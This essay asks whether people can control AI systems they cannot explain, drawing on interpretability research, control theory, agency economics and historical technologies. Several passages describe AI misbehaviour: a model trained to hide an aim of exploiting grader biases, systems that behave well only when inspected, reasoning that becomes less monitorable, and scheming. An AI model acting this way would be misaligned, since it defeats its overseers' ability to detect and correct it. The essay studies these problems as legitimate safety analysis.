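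A good summary can also reveal the kind of pattern that Towell calls invisible. Suppose 500 coins in a row are tossed at random, except that the number of heads is always even. Any 499 of them look random, so the pattern exists only across all 500. Yet a child can check it by walking along the row and remembering only whether the number of heads so far is odd or even. If the rule applied to an unknown subset of the coins, a patient person with a few more than 500 sample rows could find the subset on paper by solving simultaneous equations. Towell's claim is therefore false as a general statement about what people can discover with storage and enough time.

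It may still be true of many patterns that matter. The coins have a one-word summary, but some regularities, such as Smith's "cloud laws", may have no short summary. In Noahpinion, he gives human language as the likeliest example. Linguists looked for simple laws of language for decades, and AI systems learned to write fluently without anyone finding them. If the shortest description of a pattern takes a million pages, nobody will reduce it to four items. People can sometimes understand such a pattern one part at a time, as engineers do with an airliner, but only if the parts interact in limited ways that someone can track.

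Towell believes that the brain handles far more than seven things at once outside conscious thought. He suggests, for example, that a mechanic's hunch that an engine is about to fail is a pattern too complicated to put into words. Companies seem to rely on similar knowledge. Smith claims that nobody at Zeiss, the German optics firm, knows how it makes such good glass, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. If people can learn and use patterns that none of them can state, they are stronger than a limit of four or seven items suggests. This helps Chollet's case against premise 2 but doesn't weaken premise 3, because someone who has a hunch still cannot explain it.

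### AlphaFold

Towell cites AlphaFold as evidence that machines find patterns too wide for people to see. A protein is a chain of units, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. In a blind test in 2020, many of AlphaFold's predictions of these shapes were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. No biologist could have done this by studying the residue sequences, so in this narrow field AlphaFold's makers built something stronger than themselves.

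Towell's explanation of why people had failed is less convincing. He says that all the residues influence one another at once, and that nobody can break the problem into small pieces without losing the answer. But AlphaFold's calculation consists largely of small pieces. Biologists already knew that mutations in touching residues often occur together, so comparing related proteins gives clues about which pairs are close. AlphaFold uses these comparisons and keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues. In one central step, it revises each pair's entry by considering each of the remaining residues in turn, since the distances between three points must form a possible triangle.

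A person could follow any one of AlphaFold's operations, but nobody can follow all of them, with millions of learned parameters, and come away with a reason why a particular protein has its shape. Working memory was only one of the things people lacked before AlphaFold, whose makers had fast computers and well over 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had worked out over decades.

AlphaFold is good evidence for premise 2 and for a modest version of premise 3. Its makers cannot currently give a short account of how it reaches a prediction, though one may exist. If the calculation consists of a vast number of small steps, researchers have to investigate whether they can group those steps into something intelligible, because the limits of working memory alone don't determine the answer.

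### Following the reasoning

People often follow an argument without knowing how anyone came up with it. According to Smith in Noahpinion, an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old math problem, and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. He could study the disproof without knowing what went on inside the model. But he could not learn from the disproof why the model behaves as it does or what it will do next, which a builder needs to explain if premise 4 is right.

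An inability to follow something may also be temporary. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517, who could not tell that it would cool a house because he did not know that temperature and pressure are related. A teacher could have explained this to him. Premise 3 needs an obstacle that learning cannot remove, and a near-optimal learner should be very good at filling gaps in its knowledge, so premise 1 makes premise 3 less likely.

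A weak system can also be hard to understand. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that Epic, a hospital software company, made to warn doctors of sepsis. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had used information that often appears only after someone has recognised the illness. The developers missed this even though the system was far weaker than they were, but people found the explanation afterwards.

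Researchers in a field called interpretability now look for such explanations inside much larger systems. One of the most detailed recent attempts is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in July 2026. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, the last of which scores every word the model might produce next. The lists in the middle layers mean nothing to a human reader.

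Gurnee's group translated them into words with a method they named the Jacobian lens. They calculated how a small change in the numbers at a given layer would alter the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h ]

Here h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, h_final is the list at the last layer, and E is the average. Multiplying h by J estimates its usual effect on the last layer, which the researchers could then convert into words as the model normally does. The top words are the ones the model is, on average, disposed to output now or later.

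Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. In one, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote only the sentence. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of the model's internal activations with the rugby one, the model answered "rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time. The lens had therefore found something the model used to produce its answers, not just something that correlated with them.

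About 25 of these word components were active at a typical moment, many more than four but far fewer than Towell's 500, although several words may stand for one idea. When the researchers suppressed the most active ones, the model could still classify texts as positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on puzzles that needed several silent steps fell to near zero. Its silent reasoning seems to pass through a fairly narrow channel, part of which people can read. This counts against Towell's assumption that a system able to handle hundreds of variables must hold hundreds of them at once as it reasons.

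However, the same components accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity, and most of the rest remains unexplained. The lens also lists words without showing how they are related. A reader can guess the thought behind "spider", "legs" and "eight", but "user", "money" and "transfer" could fit a plan to help or to steal. At some points the researchers could make no sense of the words.

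They also tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader and to hide that aim. The word "reward" or "bias" appeared in the lens even when the model was asked an ordinary question such as 17 times 23, and neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden aim. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew what the aim was and which words to look for, which someone examining a new model would not know.

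*J-Space* (2026), a commentary on the website Hugging Face, notes that there have been several earlier claims of reading a model's mind. One of its examples is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), also from Anthropic, which traced how components inside the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. When that model added 36 and 59, one pathway approximated the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The paper reports that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

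### Reading what a model writes

A builder can follow some reasoning more easily by reading the steps that many models write out before they answer. Gurnee's group found that suppressing the active word components did much less harm on school mathematics problems when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally, which is a reason to take the text seriously.

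The addition example is a reason not to read too much into such text, though explaining a sum afterwards is different from writing out steps while working towards the answer. Those steps can be informative because the model uses them, but it may also do some of the work without writing it down.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which played the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, had become less monitorable, meaning it is a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Builders therefore cannot count on reasoning staying readable from one model to the next, although one case does not establish that more capable systems always become harder to read.

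## The difference between explaining a system and controlling it

Builders who cannot read how a system reasons may still be able to keep it within limits. Premise 4 denies this. Towell supports it with the remark that steering a system requires understanding its trajectory, but a system's trajectory is where it is heading, not the reasoning that takes it there. A driver whose car pulls to the left can see where it is going and correct it with the wheel without knowing whether the cause is a soft tyre or a bent axle.

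### Explaining, predicting, verifying and aligning

An explanation, in the sense premise 4 needs, is an account the builder can follow of why a system does what it does. Someone can explain a system without being able to predict it, as a physicist can explain how a die tumbles without knowing which face will come up. Prediction is also possible without explanation. A commuter may know that Monday's 8:15 is always late without knowing why. Prediction doesn't bring control either, since astronomers can forecast an eclipse to the second but can't change it.

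Verification means checking that a result or system has a stated property, without having to know how it was made. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97, even if the person who found the factors was guessing. No method can check every property of every program, but programmers routinely check particular properties of particular programs. Verification can come too late to allow correction, as when a proofreader finds a mistake in a book after the print run.

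Aligning a system means giving it goals that fit one's own. A patient under anaesthetic and her surgeon want the same outcome, but she cannot stop him if he makes a mistake, so she has alignment without control. Control is also possible without alignment. A tethered goat wants to eat the roses, but its owner can keep it on the grass with a sound rope of the right length, even if he cannot explain the goat's behaviour.

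A goat cannot untie knots, so this case doesn't refute premise 4 for powerful learners. But it does show that control doesn't require explanation by definition, so if controlling powerful learners requires explaining them, the reason must be something about the learners.

### A definition of control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that even people who write at length about loss of control seldom define control. They define it themselves as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. Someone who wins a lottery without cheating did not control the win either, because she could not win reliably. Control also includes being able to drop a goal and choose another.

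In ordinary usage, people have control *of* or *over* something, as a driver has control of a car. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave this relation out of their definition because they care about whether people get what they want. Their example is a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook and stays hungry. On their definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance when fake evidence made with AI overwhelms the courts. People might also keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without direct control over AI systems.

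Towell's argument is about control over a system, but the two senses coincide if the goal is "this system stays within its chosen limits". Chin and colleagues' point that someone can be in control with respect to one goal and not another then applies to Towell's argument. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock to the field he chooses without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company can get parcels to customers on time while its drivers decide how to drive. Premise 4 might likewise be false for the limit "never moves money without permission" and true for "never gives bad advice".

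They list four requirements for control. The controller must be able to set and reset goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have enough capacity to deal with disturbances. If parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the main one. The list does not include an explanation of the system, though sensing and deciding may require some understanding of it.

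### Feedback control

In engineering, a feedback control loop needs a target, a sensor that measures how far the system is from it, an actuator that can change the system, and a rule that turns the measured error into a correction. In a heated room, these are the chosen temperature, the thermometer, the heater and the thermostat's switching rule.

Suppose an operator can change some quantity by applying an input, and each unit of input changes it by an amount b, which she does not know. At each step she measures the error, e, and applies an input of −k times e, where k is a number she has chosen. The next error is then

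e + b · (−k · e) = (1 − kb) · e

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − kb. The error dies away if this factor lies between −1 and 1, and it does so whenever kb lies between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, any b between 0 and 4 will do. For a starting error of 8, the first three steps go like this:

| b | Factor | Error at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |
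| −1 | 1.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 |

When b is 3, the operator overshoots but still gets closer to the target with each correction. When b is 5, her corrections are so strong that each one leaves the system further from the target. When b is −1, her corrections push it in the wrong direction.

In the first two cases, she succeeds without knowing why b has the value it has. She does need to know which way her input pushes and roughly how hard. If she is less sure of the strength, she can make smaller corrections. With k = 0.1 she can tolerate any b up to 20, but if b is 1, she needs about 20 steps instead of three to bring the error down from 8 to 1.

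Delayed readings make control harder. If each correction uses the reading from one step earlier, kb has to stay below 1, which halves the range of b the operator can handle. In general, when readings are d steps old, kb has to stay below 2 · sin(π / (4d + 2)). With readings ten steps old and k = 0.5, she can handle b only up to about 0.3. This quantifies Wiener's worry about machines that act faster than people can judge them. The operator may know how the system works and still lose control of it, because she is correcting an error that has already changed.

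### Systems that respond to the controller

So far b has stayed the same. If it changes sign now and then, the operator can adapt, because she can see from a growing error that she is pushing the wrong way, and reverse. Suppose b switches between 1 and −1, with k = 0.5. The first step after each switch multiplies the error by 1.5, and every later step until the next switch halves it. Even if b switches every second step, the error shrinks by a quarter over each pair of steps. If it switches every step, she pushes the wrong way each time, unless she spots the pattern and anticipates each switch.

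Now suppose the system sets b after it registers her input. The error is 8 and she applies −4, so the system sets b to −1 and the error rises to 12. She then reverses and applies +6, but the system sets b to +1 and the error rises to 18. No rule for choosing inputs can reduce the error, because the system always sets b after she has chosen. The best she can do is apply nothing, which leaves the error unchanged.

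An explanation would not help her either, because she already knows that the system reverses whatever she does. She needs a way to influence it that the system cannot alter, such as a power switch beyond its reach. Under Premise 4, explanation is necessary for control, but this case shows that it isn't sufficient.

Explanation matters more when a system's defence is less perfect. Suppose a machine keeps within its limits only when it detects an inspection. The inspector then measures zero error every time, so feedback cannot correct the real error. If she found out how the machine recognises inspections, she could inspect it without triggering the change in behaviour. Thermostats and car engines seldom adapt to their operators in this way, though a few car makers have programmed engines to recognise emissions tests. A learner, however, might come to do so without anyone intending it. Premise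 4 is more plausible for such learners than for machines in general.

### Requisite variety

An operator also needs enough different responses. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, stated this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, the number of distinct possibilities, counted directly or in bits (1,024 possibilities is 10 bits). D is the set of possible disturbances, R is the set of responses the regulator can make, and E is the set of possible outcomes for whatever the regulator is trying to hold steady. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as when thick walls even out the temperature of a house.

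The reasoning is that if a regulator responds to two different disturbances in the same way, two different outcomes follow. Suppose there are 1,024 possible disturbances (10 bits), the regulator has 8 responses (3 bits), and buffering absorbs 2 bits. The variety of outcomes is then at least 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 bits, or 32 possible outcomes. To limit the outcome to one, the regulator would need 256 responses (8 bits).

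A popular version of the law, that a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is false because it ignores K. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving more or moving less. These are normally enough for it to find a favourable spot in a complicated environment.

A power switch also has only two positions, and switching a machine off has the same outcome for thousands of different faults. This is why Turing's suggestion of turning off the power remains such a good objection to premise 4. However, the operator loses whatever work the machine was doing, and if the machine is running a hospital's ventilators, switching it off may be worse than the fault.

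People may also have responses they never use. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do, and argue that the law applies to what it will do. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard won't keep the room warm if someone has set it never to run at full power. Likewise, the authority to shut down an AI system does little to help an official control the system if the official would never dare to use that authority.

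The operator also has to choose the right response. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* points out that a controller without knowledge has to act blindly, and that a blind action is less likely to be adequate as the variety of disturbances grows. If only one of 256 responses fits, a random choice has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. But the controller only needs to know which response goes with which disturbance. A nurse with a chart of symptoms and treatments may know this without knowing why any of the treatments work.

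### The data-rate theorem

*Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) connected Ashby's law to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much error a correction channel can remove. In the early 2000s, control theorists worked out an exact limit of this kind for systems whose errors grow on their own, like the tilt of a pencil standing on its point.

In a linear system, errors that nobody corrects grow by fixed factors, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, at each step. By the data-rate theorem, no controller can keep them bounded unless it receives more than

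Σ log₂ |λᵢ|

bits of information per step, where the sum covers only the factors greater than 1. An error that doubles at each step therefore needs more than one bit. A system with one error that doubles and another that quadruples needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

Suppose the error doubles at each step, and the controller knows it to within a range of width W. One step later, the range has doubled and new disturbances have added a width d, making it 2W + d. From a one-bit message, the controller can learn which half of this range contains the error, which leaves a width of W + d/2, so the range keeps widening at every step. A two-bit message narrows the range to a quarter, (2W + d)/4. Over repeated steps the width then settles at d/2, so the controller can keep the error small without ever knowing it exactly.

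These bits describe only where the error is, not its cause, so the theorem does not support premise 4 as it stands. But it does set a minimum rate of information that the controller needs, which cleverness cannot lower. If the error doubles every second, a person watching a dial can probably keep up. If it doubles every millisecond, the controller needs more than 1,000 bits a second, and people will have to hand the job to an automatic device or slow the system down.

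### Whether a controller needs a model

A famous theorem seems to support premise 4. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have shown that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system must model it. Chin and colleagues cite them for the view that a decision-maker needs a good model of what it acts on.

In Conant and Ashby's proof, a system and its regulator together determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of scatter that is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose the best regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by using one response more and the other less, in whichever direction makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, so it would not be the best regulator. Every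 response the best regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. This leaves a regulator with one fixed response to each state, and they call this table of states and responses a model.

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", claims much more than their theorem proves. They allow that equally successful regulators may exist that are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a regulator can count as a model even if it responds to every state in the same way. By this definition, a brick holding a door open is a model of the wind. Low entropy is also a poor test of success, because a regulator that always produced the same bad outcome would pass. In *Fixing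 The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth writes that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects more generally that this notion of a model includes systems that don't use one.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version without these gaps. Whenever a device regulates successfully, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that the device updates consistently as its sensors change. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, which is how the paper accounts for simple devices that regulate without any apparent model. Even a much stronger theorem would show only that the controller contains a model, and a builder can use a controller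 without being able to explain its model.

Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulation by feedback from regulation that acts on the causes of errors, and this distinction supports premise 4 more than their theorem does. Feedback corrects an error only after it has appeared. For example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat after the blood has cooled. In an icy wind, however, nerves in the skin detect the cold, and the cow starts producing heat before its blood cools. Feedback always leaves some variation, while regulation that acts on causes can in principle be perfect.

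If a system's first serious error would be a disaster, its builder can't wait for the error and then correct it. The builder has to recognise the causes beforehand, which takes some ability to predict the system. It's possible to predict a system without being able to explain it. But people find it hard to learn the warning signs of an event that has never happened, and an explanation of the system may be the only way to learn them.

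### World models and overseers

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proved a theorem of their own about models, and theirs has more content. They consider agents that can achieve many different goals, each a sequence of up to n smaller ones, with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Any such agent must have learned to predict its environment, and an outsider can recover the predictions from its choices alone. The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. Which one it pursues reveals which it is more likely to achieve, and enough of these choices pin down the probability, P, that a given action has a given result. The recovered value is wrong by at most

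√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and goals of up to 51 parts, an observer can estimate the probability to within 0.1 from a perfect agent's choices. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the estimate is still within about 0.14. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models of it even from agents that failed completely at some of their goals.

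One can apply this to oversight by treating the overseer as the agent and the AI system as its environment. An overseer who could steer the system through any long series of goals would then need to be able to predict its responses. Most overseers aim only to keep the system within fixed limits, and they can often work toward that one correction at a time. Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents pursuing only immediate results need no model of their environment.

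The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state of its environment to any other, and that the environment's rules never change. A system that can do irreversible harm violates the first assumption, and one that adapts to its overseer violates the second. The original proof covers only environments the agent can fully observe, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that restriction. Neither result gives premise 4 much support, because the world model predicts what will happen and need not explain anything.

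The theorem may be more useful to overseers in practice as a tool. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers who know less than their agent could extract its world model and use it to make the agent safer, for example by checking its plans. The overseers would learn how the world responds to the agent's actions, but not the agent's goals. Extraction also relies on the agent pursuing whatever goals people give it, so it would be least reliable for an agent with goals of its own.

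### How much of premise 4 survives

Premise 4 is too strong. A builder can control a system without following its reasoning if the builder can detect in time that the system is leaving its limits, has responses that will bring it back, and can learn how the system reacts to correction faster than those reactions change. A weaker premise still holds: a builder that lacks any of these three things will lose control, and sometimes it can get what it lacks only by understanding the system.

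The builder of a very capable system is most likely to lack a sensor, meaning a way to measure the system's errors. A thermometer can show how far a room is from the desired temperature, but no instrument measures the error in a thirty-year plan for running an economy. By the time the results are in, the builder has had one chance to correct the plan. Someone who could follow the reasoning behind the plan might find the mistake on the first day, and that understanding would then serve as the sensor.

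A builder that can't follow a planner's thirty-year plan has to check the planner in some other way. It could test the planner on problems whose answers it already knows, or ask for short-term forecasts and wait a month to see whether they come true. It would then have to assume that the planner is as careful with the thirty-year plan as it was with the tests. That assumption is reasonable if the planner cannot tell a test from a real request.

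## Technologies that were controlled before they were explained

People who reject premise 4 can point to many cases in which control came first and explanation came later or never. Farmers managed bulls long before anyone studied animal minds, and surgeons used ether without knowing why it worked. A builder that tests a planner because it cannot follow the plan is likewise trying to control something it cannot explain.

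### Engines, ether and propellers

James Watt added a governor to his steam engine in 1788. The engine turns a spindle with two heavy balls hanging from arms. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. Factories ran on governed engines for eighty years before the physicist James Clerk Maxwell analysed the device in *On Governors* (1868). Some governors overcorrected, so the engine repeatedly sped up and slowed down, and engineers had tried to fix this by trial and error. Maxwell wrote the motion as an equation and worked out when these swings in speed would die down and when they would grow.

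Watt's governor is a weaker example of control before explanation than it seems, because Watt could easily have explained why it slowed the engine. As in the earlier feedback example, he knew which way each correction pushed but not how strong it could safely be.

Doctors used ether before anyone could explain how it worked. On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave it to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon cut a tumour from the man's neck. Within months, surgeons in Europe were using it too. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. Researchers therefore long supposed that these drugs acted on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In the 1980s, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also act on a protein when no fat is present. Most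 researchers now look for the explanation in proteins, but they still disagree about how the drugs cause unconsciousness.

Anaesthetists could control anaesthesia without a theory of how it worked because they could watch a patient's breathing, pupils and movements, adjust the amount of vapour, and take the mask away. In the 1960s they adopted a standard measure of an anaesthetic's strength, the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon cuts. Using this measure does not require knowing how the drug works.

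Doctors learned to use anaesthetics partly from deaths. Hannah Greener, a healthy girl of 15, died under chloroform in January 1848 while a doctor was removing her toenail. The signs doctors used to judge whether a patient was asleep could also mislead them. From 1942 anaesthetists used curare, which paralyses the muscles, to make surgery easier. A paralysed patient lies still whether or not she is asleep, so some patients woke during operations and could tell nobody until afterwards.

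In 1916 William Durand and Everett Lesley began ten years of propeller tests at Stanford University. Existing propeller theories were not accurate enough for designers to rely on, so Durand and Lesley made dozens of model propellers with different blade angles, widths and other features, and measured their performance in a wind tunnel. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an engineer turned historian, calls this method parameter variation and argues that it lets engineers work without an adequate theory.

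They still needed some theory to apply the results to real aircraft. Two propellers of the same shape behave roughly alike when they have the same value of

V / (n · D)

where V is the forward speed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. A nine-foot propeller turning 20 times a second at 126 feet per second has a ratio of 0.7. A three-foot model turning 30 times a second has the same ratio in a wind of 63 feet per second. Durand and Lesley could not calculate how well a new propeller would work, but they knew what to vary and how to scale it up.

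### Animals and employees

People controlled animals, which can learn, long before they could explain heredity. They have kept dogs for at least 15,000 years, but Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity only in 1866. Breeders chose docile animals, slaughtered or castrated dangerous ones, and built fences.

A learner can also pass a test in a way the tester did not intend. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof, and a commission that examined him in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers, and Hans failed. He had been watching for a slight movement that questioners made when he reached the right number. Pfungst discovered this by changing the test, without examining the horse's brain.

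Employees are a closer match to Towell's machines, because they often know more than their employers. Economists study such arrangements in principal-agent theory, where a principal hires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose knowledge or effort the principal cannot observe.

Suppose a project will earn its owner $100,000 if it succeeds. It has an 80 per cent chance if the engineer works hard and a 40 per cent chance if she does not, and she would want at least $10,000 to make up for the hard work. The owner cannot see how hard she works, so he offers a bonus for success. Hard work raises her chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, so it pays her to work hard if

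0.4 × bonus ≥ $10,000

which means a bonus of at least $25,000. On average the owner then pays 0.8 × $25,000 = $20,000, which is $10,000 more than the effort cost her. Economists call the extra an agency rent. The owner can still expect to keep $60,000, compared with $40,000 if he offered no bonus and she took it easy.

He doesn't need to know anything about engineering. But he has to be able to tell whether the project succeeded, and the engineer has to want the money and have no easier way of getting it.

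The economist Robin Hanson used this theory in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* to answer Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described how people might lose control to AI systems without any sudden takeover. Hanson argued that Christiano's scenarios did not fit the large literature on agency failures. He imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspected that the child would be better off with cleverer agents.

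Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that real child monarchs have often done badly. Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483. His uncle Richard became his protector and took the crown within three months, and Edward disappeared. Armstrong thought Hanson's evidence came from places where strong institutions restrain agents. One commenter on his post pointed out that advisers depose adult rulers too, so the useful comparison is between the rates for children and adults. If advisers depose children no more often than adults, the gap in wisdom may not explain the depositions.

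The same commenter agreed that being deposed does not fit the agency literature well, which seems the more serious problem for Hanson. An agency rent is what a principal overpays while the arrangement lasts, and Richard ended the arrangement. Economists' models also rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals. Hanson is right that cleverness alone does not make an agent a bad bargain, but the theory was not built to predict when an agent will stop working for its principal.

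Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that even people with very bad motives mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest. She adds that incentives would probably keep a narrower range of motives in check in a more capable agent.

Some researchers apply agency theory directly to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, regards the theory and the common law of agency as robust frameworks for many of the problems with these agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined some of the behaviour that AI researchers call scheming, such as "deferred subversion". But an employer's usual remedies depend on the employee needing a salary, and it is unclear what an AI system needs from its owner.

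An owner's instructions also leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* compares the goals people give AI systems to contracts, which cannot cover every situation. When people make contracts with each other, courts and custom fill many of the gaps. A courier whose contract says only "as fast as possible" knows he must still stop at red lights.

### What made control work

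Six conditions account for most of the success in these cases:

1. People could try many times, as Durand and Lesley did with their propellers.
2. They could survive the failures and learn from them. A bad dose of chloroform killed one patient, and the doctor could change the dose for the next.
3. They could measure whether the thing was working.
4. It behaved in use as it had in trials. A propeller cannot tell a wind tunnel from the sky.
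5. They could stop it, by closing a valve, removing a mask or dismissing an employee.
6. It did not adapt to defeat them. Ether does not learn what the anaesthetist is watching for.

Some of the cases only partly met these conditions. Employees, for example, learn what their managers check, but managers also learn, and they can call on courts and police.

### When a condition fails

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba after 1,290 flights, and in April another broke up near Naples after about 900. In de Havilland's own tests, a section of the cabin had lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles before failing. But engineers had earlier tested the same section at twice the normal pressure, which strengthened the metal around its weak points. The test section was therefore tougher than the aircraft in service, so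 condition 4 was not met. Investigators found the cause by putting a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure inside the cabin until it burst.

Antibiotics failed on condition 6. Doctors were using penicillin widely by the late 1940s, before anyone had worked out how it kills bacteria. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of *Staphylococcus* infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14 per cent in 1946 to 59 per cent in 1948, because the drug killed the susceptible bacteria and left the resistant ones to multiply. Chemists learned that resistant bacteria made an enzyme that destroyed penicillin, and designed methicillin to withstand it, but this explanation helped only for a while. Doctors began using methicillin around 1960, and British researchers reported resistant strains in 1961.

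The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with a program that an American fund company was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to match 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon fast trading programs were raising it by passing the same contracts back and forth. As a result, the fund's program sold faster as real buyers disappeared. At its lowest, the Dow Jones share index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day.

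Then the exchange's safety system halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Regulators published their explanation almost five months later. Condition 3 had failed, but condition 5 held, and the pause ended the crash without requiring anyone to understand it.

### Forms of control for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor place AI among these technologies. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object that debates about AI control concentrate on the extremes of relying on the system's own values and having a person approve every decision. They think approving every decision loses most of the benefit of automation. Either the person ends up approving everything without checking, or a less careful competitor takes the business.

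One proposal is to control AI systems with methods from older engineering, which don't require anyone to follow the system's reasoning. A fail-safe puts a system into a harmless state when it breaks, and a circuit breaker halts a system when some reading passes a limit. The rule of least privilege, from computer security, gives a program access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. Where people are too slow, as in parts of running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic controls and leave people in charge of the whole.

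Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might try to steal them, but its owner would then shut it down and redesign it. They consider deception by AI a "mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a system's insides.

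The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people are not waiting for proof of reliability. Its best example is the American military, which already uses AI widely and asked Anthropic for unrestricted access to its model for "all lawful purposes". Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly left military AI out of their discussion of arms races, so the example exposes a gap in their case more than it refutes it. The essay also directly challenges condition 2 by arguing that a system need not be error-prone to be dangerous, since a single failure might be enough. Shutting down the robot after its first theft teaches its owner something useful only because stealing paperclips does so little harm.

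### Using what nobody understands

Noah Smith suggests that people could use AI to control plasma, turbulent air or even parts of the economy through "cloud laws", without ever reducing them to principles a student could learn.

Something like this has already happened with plasma. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that they had trained a neural network to shape the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor by adjusting 19 magnetic coils. Conditions were favourable because the network was trained in a simulator, instruments measured the plasma's position, and plasma does not adapt to attempts to control it. But Smith is describing control over the world by means of AI, and someone who steers plasma with a network she cannot explain controls the plasma only as long as she controls the network.

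In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain wrote that people run up "intellectual debt" when they use answers they cannot explain. Medicine has long relied on some answers of this kind. Knowing how two drugs work may let a doctor foresee that they will interact badly. Without that knowledge, the doctor must wait for somebody to try them together. A hundred drugs make 4,950 pairs to test, and a thousand make 499,500. Zittrain feared that machine learning would spread the same problem to many other fields, as people fed the output of one unexplained system into another.

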